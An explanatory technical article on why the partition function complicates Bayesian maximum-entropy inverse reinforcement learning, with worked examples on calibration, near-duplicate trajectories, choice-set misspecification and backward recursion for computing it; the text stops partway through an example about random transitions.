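# Why the partition function makes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning hard, and how variational posteriors approximate it

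## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. The reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total reward. IRL is useful because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. For example, a designer might reward a car for matching the speed of traffic when merging onto a motorway but leave out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, and would then have to keep tuning the reward. Stuart Russell gave the problem its current name in 1998, though control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s as inverse optimal control. *A Survey of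 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists helicopter aerobatics and route prediction for taxis among the uses of IRL.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) introduced one of the most widely used forms of IRL. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that better behaviour is exponentially more likely, which gives every demonstration a definite probability under every candidate reward. The denominator of that probability, called the partition function, is a sum over everything the agent could have done. It changes with the candidate reward, and in most realistic tasks the sum is too large to compute. Variational methods replace the exact probability distribution over rewards with a simpler one, but they still need a way to handle the partition function.

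### States, trajectories and rewards

Most IRL work models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. In the standard IRL problem, the learner knows every part of the MDP except the reward function.

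When a driver travels from home to work, the state is the stretch of road the car is on, and the action is the driver's choice at the next junction. A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end, here one complete trip. A demonstration is a trajectory that the driver supplied, for example as a GPS trace, and K is the number of demonstrations.

The reward function has unknown parameters θ. In the standard case, it is linear in features. The analyst chooses measurable properties of a trajectory, Φ(τ), and θ holds one weight for each, so the total reward is R(τ, θ) = θ · Φ(τ). Suppose the driver cares about minutes and turns, and has three possible routes. With a weight of −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per turn, the total rewards are as follows.

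| Route | Minutes | Turns | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back streets | 20 | 4 | −6 |
| Ring road | 25 | 0 | −5 |
| City centre | 30 | 2 | −7 |

Ziebart and colleagues worked on a full-sized version of this problem. Their model of the roads around Pittsburgh had over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions, with 22 features such as road type, speed and type of turn. The demonstrations came from GPS data covering more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks.

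### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the driver takes the ring road every day and, for now, that the driver always picks the best route. The ring road is at least as good as the back streets if five extra minutes are no worse than four turns, so a turn must be at least as bad for this driver as 75 seconds of driving. The ring road is better than the city centre for anyone who dislikes both minutes and turns. Even a thousand identical trips would not show whether a turn is as bad as two minutes of driving or ten. Doubling both weights leaves the best route unchanged, and if both weights are zero, every route is equally good, so the ring road is still optimal.

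Early work on inverse reinforcement learning studied this ambiguity. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave a four-state example in which an agent keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random to one of three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain this behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot show which of them is rewarded.

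Some of the ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. The exact results concern agents whose choices are somewhat random, in the way that maximum-entropy models describe. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) contains a simple count. With n states and k actions, an unrestricted reward function has n × k unknown numbers. A fully known policy fixes only n × (k − 1) of them, because the action probabilities in each state must add to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the whole family of rewards that produce a policy π*:

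R(s, a) = f(s) + λ log π*(a | s) − γ E[f(s′) | s, a]

Here λ sets how random the agent's choices are, s′ is the next state, and f can be any function of the state (subject to a mild technical condition). The two terms in f add a bonus for the current state and subtract the expected discounted bonus for the next state. Over a long trajectory these terms cancel except for the bonus at the start, which the agent receives whatever it does, so it has no reason to act differently. This kind of change is called potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, showing that with a fixed starting distribution and fixed transitions, demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the optimal policy never reaches.

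A reward with two weights rules out most of this freedom, since few functions f can be built from minutes and turns. But this restriction comes from the analyst's choice of features, and the demonstrations cannot confirm that the choice was right.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add the uncertainty that comes from having few demonstrations. For both reasons, they argue for learning a posterior, which is a probability distribution over θ that combines prior beliefs with the data. They point out that the IRL systems used at large scale, for navigation in Google Maps and for driving in heavy traffic, generally learn a single estimate. The difference matters when circumstances change, for example when a new route would have three fewer turns but take nine minutes longer. With a single estimate of 2.5 minutes per turn, the system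 would reject the route. A posterior gives the probability that the true figure is above three minutes, and if that probability is large, it may be sensible to ask the driver or wait for another demonstration.

Not every user needs the whole distribution. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for someone who only wants a policy for the same environment, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss, though the mean still has to be computed from the posterior. They also warn against using the single most probable reward, which takes less computation but can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) observe in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* that many applications of maximum-entropy IRL use this most probable reward.

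### The maximum-entropy model

A posterior requires a likelihood, meaning the probability of a demonstration given θ. If the driver were perfectly optimal, one wrong turn would rule out the true reward altogether. The maximum-entropy model allows for mistakes:

p(τ | θ) = exp(β R(τ, θ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(β R(τ′, θ)) over all possible trajectories τ′

Ziebart and colleagues derived it by looking for a distribution over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrator's. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the highest entropy to avoid assuming anything beyond the match. For deterministic transitions, that distribution has the exponential form above, with θ as the weights that enforce the match. When trajectories are continuous, as for a robot arm, the sum over them becomes an integral.

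The rationality coefficient, β, describes how strongly the demonstrator favours higher reward. At β = 0, the driver in the example picks each route one time in three. At β = 1, the probabilities are 67% for the ring road, 24% for the back streets and 9% for the city centre, and at β = 5 the ring road has over 99%. As β goes to infinity, the driver becomes optimal. The 2008 formula has no β, which is the same as setting it to 1. With a linear reward, only the product βθ affects the probabilities, so a careful driver with mild preferences can look exactly like a careless one with strong preferences. Analysts therefore usually fix β in advance. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) treats it as a setting for the designer to choose.

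With β fixed, occasional departures from the best route become informative. All-zero weights now imply that the driver chooses at random, and a month on the ring road is strong evidence against that. Given enough trips, the relative frequencies of the three routes determine both weights.

The model assigns probability to whole trajectories, whereas the likelihood that Ramachandran and Amir used assigns it to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths between two points, two of which share their first step. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that normalises at each junction gives the two overlapping paths a quarter each and the separate path one half, although the driver has no reason to prefer it. On the withheld taxi trips, the most likely path under the maximum-entropy model matched 78.8%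 of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

Random transitions complicate the formula. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, note that the transition probabilities along a demonstration do not depend on θ, so they drop out when one compares two candidate rewards, but they remain inside Z(θ). Ziebart and colleagues handled random transitions only approximately, by assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets each action depend only on what has already happened. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

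### Bayes' rule and its two normalising constants

If the driver chooses each trip independently, the likelihoods of the K demonstrations multiply, and Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | τ₁, …, τ_K) = p(θ) · exp(β Σₖ R(τₖ, θ)) / [ Z(θ)^K · p(τ₁, …, τ_K) ]

where p(θ) is the prior. Two normalising constants stand in the denominator. The partition function Z(θ) comes from the likelihood and appears once for each demonstration. (If the trips have different starting points or destinations, each has its own partition function, and Z(θ)^K becomes a product of K different ones.) The other constant, p(τ₁, …, τ_K), is the evidence, the probability of the demonstrations averaged over the prior:

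p(τ₁, …, τ_K) = ∫ p(θ) · exp(β Σₖ R(τₖ, θ)) / Z(θ)^K dθ

Z(θ) is a sum over trajectories for a fixed θ, so its value depends on θ. The evidence is a sum over values of θ for fixed demonstrations, so it is a single number, and omitting it rescales the posterior without changing its shape. Omitting Z(θ) generally does change the shape, because the likelihood uses Z(θ) to compare each demonstration with the alternative trajectories.

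Either constant can be hard to compute while the other is easy. With two weights, the evidence can be approximated on a grid of 100 by 100 points, but each of the 10,000 points needs its own value of Z(θ), which on a real road network is a sum over an enormous number of routes. With three routes and a thousand weights, Z(θ) has only three terms, but the evidence is an integral in a thousand dimensions. When both are too hard to compute, the posterior is doubly intractable, a term from Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay's *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012). *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applied the term to a related problem, in which the data are a reward function that a designer wrote and the unknown is the reward the designer meant. There, according to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), computing the likelihood's constant requires a new policy for every reward the designer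 might have written, whereas computing the posterior's constant requires no additional planning.

People often confuse Z(θ) with the evidence, partly because papers name them inconsistently. Murray and colleagues recommend calling Z(θ) the "partition function", because "constant" is a misleading name for something that varies with the parameters. Hoegerman and Losey use "partition function" for the evidence and call Z(θ) the "normalizing function". *Active Inverse Reward Design* uses the letter Z for both. Ramachandran and Amir combine everything into one constant, Z′, and say it causes no trouble because their sampling algorithm needs only ratios of posterior densities. This is correct for the evidence, but their likelihood also has a normalising constant that changes with the reward and does not cancel from these ratios. The claim that a method "avoids the normalising constant" could therefore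 refer to either quantity, so it helps to check which one is meant.

### Approximating the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior by a random walk through values of θ. At each step it proposes a new value and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the posterior densities at the new and old values, so that in the long run the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability. The evidence cancels in this ratio because it is the same for both values, but the partition function remains because it changes with θ.

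Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions q(θ), such as Gaussians, and adjusts the mean and variance until q is as close as possible to the posterior p(θ). Closeness is usually measured by the KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ) over values of θ drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if q and p swap places. Bajgar and colleagues consider variational inference to need notably less computation than MCMC, which can sample from the true posterior but scales poorly to many dimensions. However, q can never take a shape outside its family, no matter how long the optimisation runs. The evidence again causes no difficulty, because its logarithm enters the divergence as a term that does not depend on q. The term K log Z(θ) depends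 on θ, so the optimiser needs its average under every q it tries.

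## How the partition function compares a demonstration with the alternatives

For a single demonstration τ, the logarithm of the maximum-entropy likelihood is a difference of two terms:

log p(τ | θ) = β R(τ, θ) − log Z(θ)

The first term is β times the demonstration's reward under θ. The second depends on the rewards of everything the demonstrator could have done. A high reward is therefore weak evidence for θ if most of the alternatives would have earned as much, and a low reward can be strong evidence if the alternatives would have earned even less.

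### An example with four trajectories

Suppose a task has four possible trajectories, and the reward depends on two features. The demonstrator chooses trajectory A. Before we see this choice, two candidate rewards are equally likely: θ₁ = (2, 0), which gives weight only to the first feature, and θ₂ = (2, 2), which gives weight to both. The rationality coefficient β is 1.

| Trajectory | Features | Reward under θ₁ | Reward under θ₂ |
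|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| C | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum | | 2 | 4 |

A earns 2 under both candidates, but it is a much better choice under θ₁, where no trajectory earns more, than under θ₂, where it is average and C earns twice as much. Someone who valued the second feature would probably have chosen a trajectory that has it. An analyst who ignores Z would miss this difference and give each candidate a posterior probability of 0.50, even after a hundred demonstrations of A.

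The partition function accounts for this. Z(θ₁) is 2e² + 2, or about 16.8, and Z(θ₂) is e⁴ + 2e² + 1, or about 70.4. A then has probability 0.44 under θ₁ and 0.10 under θ₂, which gives θ₁ a posterior probability of 0.81.

The same problem arises when some tasks have larger rewards than others. Eysenbach and colleagues study agents that learn several tasks at once and reuse old trajectories by relabelling each one with the task it fits best. In their example with two tasks, assigning each trajectory to the task that gives it the highest reward sends both trajectories to the task with larger rewards. Subtracting each task's log Z from its rewards before making the assignment gives one trajectory to each task.

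Visit counts can mislead in a similar way. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in state 1, where one action keeps it there and the other moves it to state 2 with probability one half. Once in state 2, it cannot leave. An agent that wants to reach state 2 always takes the second action, but with a discount factor of 0.5 it still spends two thirds of its discounted time in state 1, because the move often fails. The forward-backward representation, an earlier method by Touati and Ollivier, infers rewards from how often the demonstrator visits each state, so it assigns state 1 the higher reward and produces a policy that stays there. Comparing the demonstration with the alternatives corrects this mistake, because the agent could have spent all its time in state 1 but chose not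 to.

### Average reward and average exponentiated reward

Wantlin and colleagues explain the partition function Z as a kind of average reward over all possible trajectories, so a demonstration supports a goal if its reward is above the average for that goal. This is a good first approximation, but Z contains the average *exponentiated* reward, which can behave quite differently.

With N possible trajectories, Z(θ) is N times the average of exp(β R), and so

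log Z(θ) = log N + log( average of exp(β R(τ′, θ)) )

Because log N is the same for every θ, it cancels from the posterior. Hoegerman and Losey point out that for continuous trajectories, a constant volume replaces N and also cancels. The demonstration is then measured against the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward. Exponentiating before averaging gives the best trajectories extra weight. If half the trajectories earn 0 and half earn 4, the average reward is 2, but at β = 1 the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward is 3.3.

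The size of β determines how much this matters. For small β, exp(β R) is approximately 1 + βR + β²R²/2. Let m be the average reward over all trajectories and v its variance. The average of the approximation is 1 + βm + β²(m² + v)/2, and taking the logarithm (using log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2) leaves

log( average of exp(β R) ) = βm + β²v/2 + …

where the remaining terms contain β³ and higher powers. The average reward is therefore the right yardstick for a demonstrator who chooses almost at random. As β grows, the variance starts to count as well. A large variance means that a demonstrator had more to gain by choosing well, so a middling result is less impressive.

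For large β, the trajectory with the highest reward, M, dominates the average of exp(βR) over the N trajectories. This average is at most exp(βM), and it is at least exp(βM)/N because the best trajectory alone contributes that much. Its logarithm therefore lies between βM − log N and βM. Dividing by β shows that the value we compare a demonstration's reward with tends to M as β grows.

In the four-trajectory example, where β = 1, each choice of yardstick gives a different posterior:

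| Yardstick | Value for θ₁ | Value for θ₂ | Posterior for θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Z ignored) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average reward | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Average reward plus half the variance | 1.5 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Log of average exponentiated reward (exact) | 1.43 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| Maximum reward | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |

The exact yardstick always lies between the average and the maximum. Here, using the average makes the posterior underconfident and using the maximum makes it overconfident. An example below shows the opposite pattern, which is possible because the posterior depends on the difference between the yardsticks for two candidates. With K demonstrations, the log posterior contains K log Z(θ), so any error in the yardstick is multiplied by K.

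Hoegerman and Losey prove that the error from using the maximum reward disappears as β goes to infinity. They also prove that, in this limit, the maximum does at least as well as an average of exponentiated rewards over a finite random sample, since the sample may miss the best trajectory. Their proof assumes that each θ has a single best trajectory, and the result can fail when there are ties. Suppose the demonstrator in the example chooses C instead of A, and β is very large. Under θ₂, C is the only best trajectory, so its probability approaches 1. Under θ₁, C ties with A, so its probability approaches 1/2. The exact posterior for θ₁ therefore approaches 1/3, but using the maximum reward gives 1/2 however large β becomes, because the maximum doesn't depend on how many trajectories tie for best.

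### How the comparison changes the reward weights

The same comparison determines which way a demonstration pushes θ. For a linear reward, R(τ, θ) = θ · Φ(τ), the gradient of log Z is

∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) Σ β Φ(τ′) exp(β θ · Φ(τ′)) = β Σ p(τ′ | θ) Φ(τ′)

The last sum is the expected feature vector when the model with parameters θ chooses the trajectory, written E_θ[Φ]. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

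∇ log p(τ | θ) = β ( Φ(τ) − E_θ[Φ] )

or demonstrated features minus expected features. At θ₁ in the example, the model expects features of (0.88, 0.50). The demonstration has (1, 0), so the gradient is (0.12, −0.50). It slightly raises the weight on the first feature, which the model already expected to see, and lowers the weight on the second, which appeared less often than expected. At θ₂ the model expects (0.88, 0.88), and the push against the second weight is stronger, at −0.88.

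With several demonstrations, the average of their features replaces Φ(τ), and the gradient is zero when the model's expected features match that average. Ziebart and colleagues note that if the true reward is linear in the same features, a learner that matches the demonstrator's expected features also earns the same expected reward, even if its weights are wrong. This gradient is still standard, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents it as the way to fit the weights in maximum-entropy IRL.

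For linear rewards, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is −β² times the covariance of the features under the model. It is never positive in any direction, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local peak. But there may be no peak. If the only demonstration is A, no finite weights make the expected features exactly (1, 0), and the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight goes to infinity and the second to minus infinity. A suitable prior, such as a Gaussian, prevents this by adding a gradient that pulls the weights back. More varied demonstrations also help. If the demonstrator chooses A twice, C once and D once, the average features are (0.75, 0.25), and the likelihood peaks at weights of 1.10 and −1.10.

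When a neural network computes the reward, the gradient of R with respect to θ replaces the features in this formula, and the guarantee against local peaks no longer holds.

### Constants cancel, and when Z can be ignored

Suppose a candidate reward gives every trajectory an extra c points. This multiplies the numerator of the likelihood and every term in Z(θ) by exp(βc), so the probabilities stay the same, even if c is different for each θ. The likelihood therefore depends only on differences in reward between trajectories.

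*Inverse Reward Design* calls this role of the normalising constant calibration. In its model, the constant measures how well a candidate true reward rates the behaviour produced by all the reward functions the designer could have written. A candidate gains no advantage by assigning every trajectory a higher reward. The paper proves that shifting all the features by a fixed vector φ₀ leaves the posterior unchanged, both in its own model and in maximum-entropy IRL. The proof is the cancellation above, with c = θ · φ₀.

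Because a demonstration is compared only with the available trajectories, it gives no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value on all of them. The weight adds the same amount to every trajectory's reward and cancels, so (with independent priors on the weights) its posterior equals its prior. In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot in an environment with grass and dirt but no lava. The reward does not penalise lava, but a penalty would have made no difference in that environment, so the robot should remain uncertain about lava when it later encounters some.

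Hoegerman and Losey show how badly inference can go without calibration. A robot is learning whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically, and a demonstration is a single angle s, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). The reward is −5(s + 1) if the person wants the cup horizontal and −(π/2 − s) if they want it vertical. Holding the cup exactly horizontally earns −5 under the horizontal reward, the best possible score, and −1.57 under the vertical reward, the worst possible. With β = 1 and equal priors, the exact posterior probability that the person wants the cup horizontal is 0.95. A robot that ignores Z compares −5 with −1.57 and gets 0.03. Because the vertical reward is higher at every angle, this robot would conclude that the person probably wants the cup vertical after any demonstration.

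Adding 5 to the horizontal reward at every angle doesn't change the person's preferences, and the exact posterior stays at 0.95. But the posterior that ignores Z jumps from 0.03 to 0.83. Simpler comparisons can err in either direction. In the cup example, comparing with the average reward gives 0.99, which is too high, and comparing with the maximum gives 0.83, which is too low.

Ignoring Z is safe when it has the same value for every θ. Hoegerman and Losey state that, for linear rewards whose weight vectors all have length 1, this happens exactly when the possible feature vectors form a sphere centred at zero. They consider this hard to achieve in practice, since every feature vector would need the same length. A robot arm's features might be close to zero when it stays low and upright, but close to one when it moves high and tilts.

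Their condition needs a correction, because their proof considers which feature vectors are possible but not how many trajectories have each one. Take a single feature that equals +1 on three trajectories and −1 on a fourth, with candidate weights of +1 and −1. In one dimension, the two feature values form a sphere centred at zero, but at β = 1, Z is 8.5 for the positive weight and 3.8 for the negative one, because more trajectories lie on the positive side. Conversely, trajectories whose feature vectors are spread evenly through a solid ball give a constant Z, even though the vectors differ in length. A sufficient condition is that the distribution of features over all trajectories is the same in every direction.

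It is easier to shift the features so that their average over all trajectories is zero. Every candidate then has an average reward of zero, so ignoring Z is equivalent to comparing the demonstration's reward with the average reward. In the four-trajectory example, this raises the posterior for θ₁ from 0.50 to 0.73, compared with the exact value of 0.81. The approximation still omits the variance and all later terms, so it gets worse as β or the weights grow.

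Calibration can also matter after the posterior is known. *Inverse Reward Design* describes a cautious planner that samples several rewards from the posterior and picks the action with the best worst-case score. If there are two actions and the features are shifted so that one action's features are all zero, that action scores 0 under every reward. The planner then chooses it unless the other action is better under every sampled reward, even though the shift is arbitrary. Each sampled reward therefore needs a reference point. One option is to subtract its log Z, which turns each score into the log-probability of the trajectory. In a preliminary test, it worked better to subtract the reward of the training environment's average features. According to the paper, this may be because the training and test environments were similar, and the best choice probably depends on the situation.

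### Which trajectories count as alternatives

An average over alternatives depends on which alternatives are included and how much weight each one has. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this explicit by writing the partition function (with β = 1) as

Z(θ) = Σ q(τ′) exp(R(τ′, θ))

where q is a reference weight for each trajectory. In maximum-entropy IRL, q contains only the probabilities of the environment's transitions. A related method, relative-entropy IRL, multiplies these by the probability that some baseline policy would choose the same actions. The two methods otherwise have the same form.

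The choice of q can matter even in small problems. In Ziebart and colleagues' example with three equally good paths, a baseline driver who picks at random at each junction makes q larger for the separate path than for either of the two overlapping ones. Relative-entropy IRL then gives the same uneven probabilities as the action-by-action model, instead of one third for each path. The demonstrations alone do not determine which set of weights is right, because that depends on how people choose between similar options.

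*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) argues that the standard weights are often wrong. If a person can pass an obstacle on the left or right by equally good paths, the maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, nearly identical to the first, lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, although the person's real options have hardly changed. Economists and psychologists had already noticed this problem in the choice model that the maximum-entropy formula comes from. The problem is hard to avoid with trajectories because a continuous space always contains many slight variations on any path, and some regions contain more of them than others.

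Near-duplicate trajectories affect inference as well as prediction. Suppose the four-trajectory example had ten copies of A instead of one. The copies add the same amount to Z under both candidates, which brings the ratio of the two Z values closer to 1 and lowers the posterior for θ₁ from 0.81 to 0.62. Ten copies of C would raise it from 0.81 to 0.87, because C is worth more under θ₂ and so increases Z(θ₂) more than Z(θ₁). In both cases the demonstrator's preferences and the demonstration are unchanged.

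Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction with a browser-based study of 77 people. In the control group, who saw one good path on each side of an obstacle, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. From the control group's preferences, the maximum-entropy model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left. If people treated the three right-hand paths as a single option, the figure would stay at 47.5%. In the study, 41% went left. This differs significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%, though with 37 people the uncertainty ranges from roughly 25% to 57%. The study is fairly good evidence that people do not count near-duplicates as fully separate options, and weaker evidence that they ignore them completely.

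Their remedy, which they call LESS (for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(τ | θ) ∝ exp(β R(τ, θ)) / d(τ), with d(τ) = ∫ s(τ, τ′) dτ′

The similarity s(τ, τ′) is largest when two trajectories have the same features and decreases as a Gaussian function of the distance between their features. The rate of decrease depends on a bandwidth, which is chosen to best fit a sample of trajectories. Ten identical copies then together get the weight of a single trajectory, which restores the posterior of 0.81 in the example. In the notation of Snoswell and colleagues, LESS is another choice of q that gives less weight to trajectories where they are dense.

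The correction matters most when demonstrations fall in sparse regions. Under the standard model, these demonstrations have a lot of influence, while those in crowded regions have little because many similar trajectories with similar rewards inflate Z. In a set with both kinds, the sparse demonstrations can dominate the posterior. In one of Bobu and colleagues' simulations, this happened to make the standard model confident in the correct reward, while LESS remained divided between two explanations. They note that if the sparse demonstrations had supported the other explanation, the standard model would have been just as confident in the wrong reward.

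The evidence that LESS improves inference is mixed. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference was more accurate when it used the model that had generated the data, so the benefit depends on people behaving as LESS assumes. A second experiment used demonstrations from 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The researchers approximated Z with random sets of 10 to 1,000 trajectories and measured how much the posterior changed from one set to another. For single demonstrations in a task that involved avoiding a laptop, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than the standard model with up to 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the standard model. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could not show which posterior was more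 accurate.

LESS also depends on having the right features for judging similarity, which may include features that have no effect on the reward. For example, someone who cares only about distance may still see all the paths to the right of an obstacle as one option. If the analyst leaves out a feature that makes two trajectories feel different to the demonstrator, LESS will wrongly treat them as duplicates.

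A related problem occurs when developers train language models on human comparisons between pairs of responses. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two rewards. The model's normalising constant has only two terms, so duplicates cannot inflate it, but they can still distort the result by appearing in many comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-duplicate responses can significantly change the reward learned by the standard fitting method. They propose a version that weights responses by their similarity to others. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the weighted method is robust to near-duplicates if people's preferences change smoothly as the responses change.

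A different kind of error comes from including options that the demonstrator never considered, or leaving out options that they did. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that counts the cheaper pack as a rejected alternative will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, in the four-trajectory example, if the demonstrator did not know that C was possible, the correct posterior for θ₁ is 0.63, but an analyst who includes C in the sum gets 0.81.

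Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in which a person chose the best path available to them through a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred the reward from that choice while assuming a different set of alternatives. When both sets contained the best path, robots that assumed too few alternatives tended to be overconfident, and robots that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. Most of these mistakes were harmless, since the median loss of reward was zero in every condition. The worst losses came when the two sets only partly overlapped and the robot's set contained an excellent path that the person did not have. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst in the robot's set under the true reward, and the robot concludes that the person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

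Such a mismatch can come from an ordinary misunderstanding. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because that is what "goal" usually means. The robot treated reaching the goal as one feature among several, so it also counted a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Every path the person considered crossed some lava, but the robot took the crossing as a deliberate choice and learned a badly wrong reward. In their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues also limited which alternatives to count. They summed over a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of every route up to a given length, to save time and limit routes that go round in circles.

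## When the partition function can be computed exactly, and when it cannot

Suppose a robot moves around an 8 × 8 grid for 20 steps, and at each step it can go in one of four directions or stay where it is. From a given starting square it has 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible action sequences. If every action has a predictable result, Z(θ) has one term per sequence, and a computer adding a billion terms a second would need more than a day to compute it for a single θ. A backward pass computes the same value with 6,400 small updates.

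### The backward recursion

The shortcut works because the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, and because the robot's options depend only on where it is now. All trajectories that reach a given square with seven steps left have the same possible continuations, so the computer has to add up those continuations only once.

Let Zₙ(s) be the sum of exp(β × reward) over every way of continuing from state s for n more steps. With no steps left the remaining reward is zero, so Z₀(s) = 1. With n steps left,

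Zₙ(s) = Σₐ exp(β r(s, a)) · Zₙ₋₁(s′)

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the state that the action leads to. After T rounds, the value at the starting state is Z(θ). Each of the 20 rounds covers 64 squares and 5 actions, which makes 64 × 5 × 20 = 6,400 updates. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe maximum-entropy IRL over trajectories as intractable for long trajectories, because their number grows exponentially with length. That is true of listing them. With the recursion, doubling the length only doubles the work.

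The four-trajectory example from the previous section shows the recursion on a small scale. Its trajectories come from two yes-or-no choices, whether to collect the first feature and whether to collect the second. Under θ₂ each choice adds a reward of 2 or 0. With one choice left the sum is e² + 1, or 8.39, and with two left it is (e² + 1) × 8.39 = 70.4, the same value as before. With 20 such choices there would be over a million trajectories, but the recursion would need only 20 sums of two terms.

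Some rewards depend on history. For example, a robot that delivers coffee should earn a reward at the office only if it has already visited the coffee machine. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) handles this by adding a small memory to the state. With a three-state memory, the 8 × 8 grid has 192 states instead of 64, and the recursion applies again.

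Z can be infinite when trajectories have no maximum length. Suppose a driver near home can circle the block in two ways, each with a reward of −0.5. At β = 1, every extra lap doubles the number of trajectories but multiplies the weight of each by only 0.61, so each lap adds more to Z than the one before and Z is infinite. With a reward of −1 per lap, it would be finite. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the reward weights that best fit a set of completed trips always give a finite Z, but an algorithm exploring the whole posterior will also try other reward weights. Where Z is infinite, the likelihood is zero, and a backward pass that stops at a fixed length can hide this by returning a large finite number for Z.

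### The logarithm of Z is a soft value

Taking logarithms turns the recursion into a planning algorithm. Write Vₙ(s) for log Zₙ(s). Then

Qₙ(s, a) = β r(s, a) + Vₙ₋₁(s′)

Vₙ(s) = log Σₐ exp(Qₙ(s, a))

and log Z(θ) is V at the starting state with all T steps left. Value iteration, a standard planning method, uses the same equations except that V is the maximum of Q over the actions. Here the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum, and so V is called a soft value. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that the two nearly agree when the Q-values are large. Evaluating Z(θ) once therefore takes about as much work as planning once for an agent whose reward is θ.

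The same pass gives the demonstrator's policy, which chooses action a with probability exp(Qₙ(s, a) − Vₙ(s)). When we multiply these probabilities along a trajectory, the soft values cancel in pairs, leaving exp(βR) divided by Z(θ). A forward pass from the starting state then computes how often this policy is expected to visit each state, which gives the expected features needed for the gradient.

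Working with logarithms throughout is better in practice because double-precision arithmetic overflows when βR exceeds about 709, which a long trajectory can easily reach. Snoswell and colleagues recommend the usual remedy of subtracting the largest Q-value before exponentiating and adding it back after taking the logarithm.

### Random transitions and lucky outcomes

Suppose the driver from the first section can take the ring road, for a total reward of −5, or a shortcut over a level crossing. The shortcut's total reward is −1 if the barrier is up and −15 if it is down. Each happens half the time, and the driver must choose a route before seeing the barrier. The shortcut's average reward is −8, so the ring road is better.

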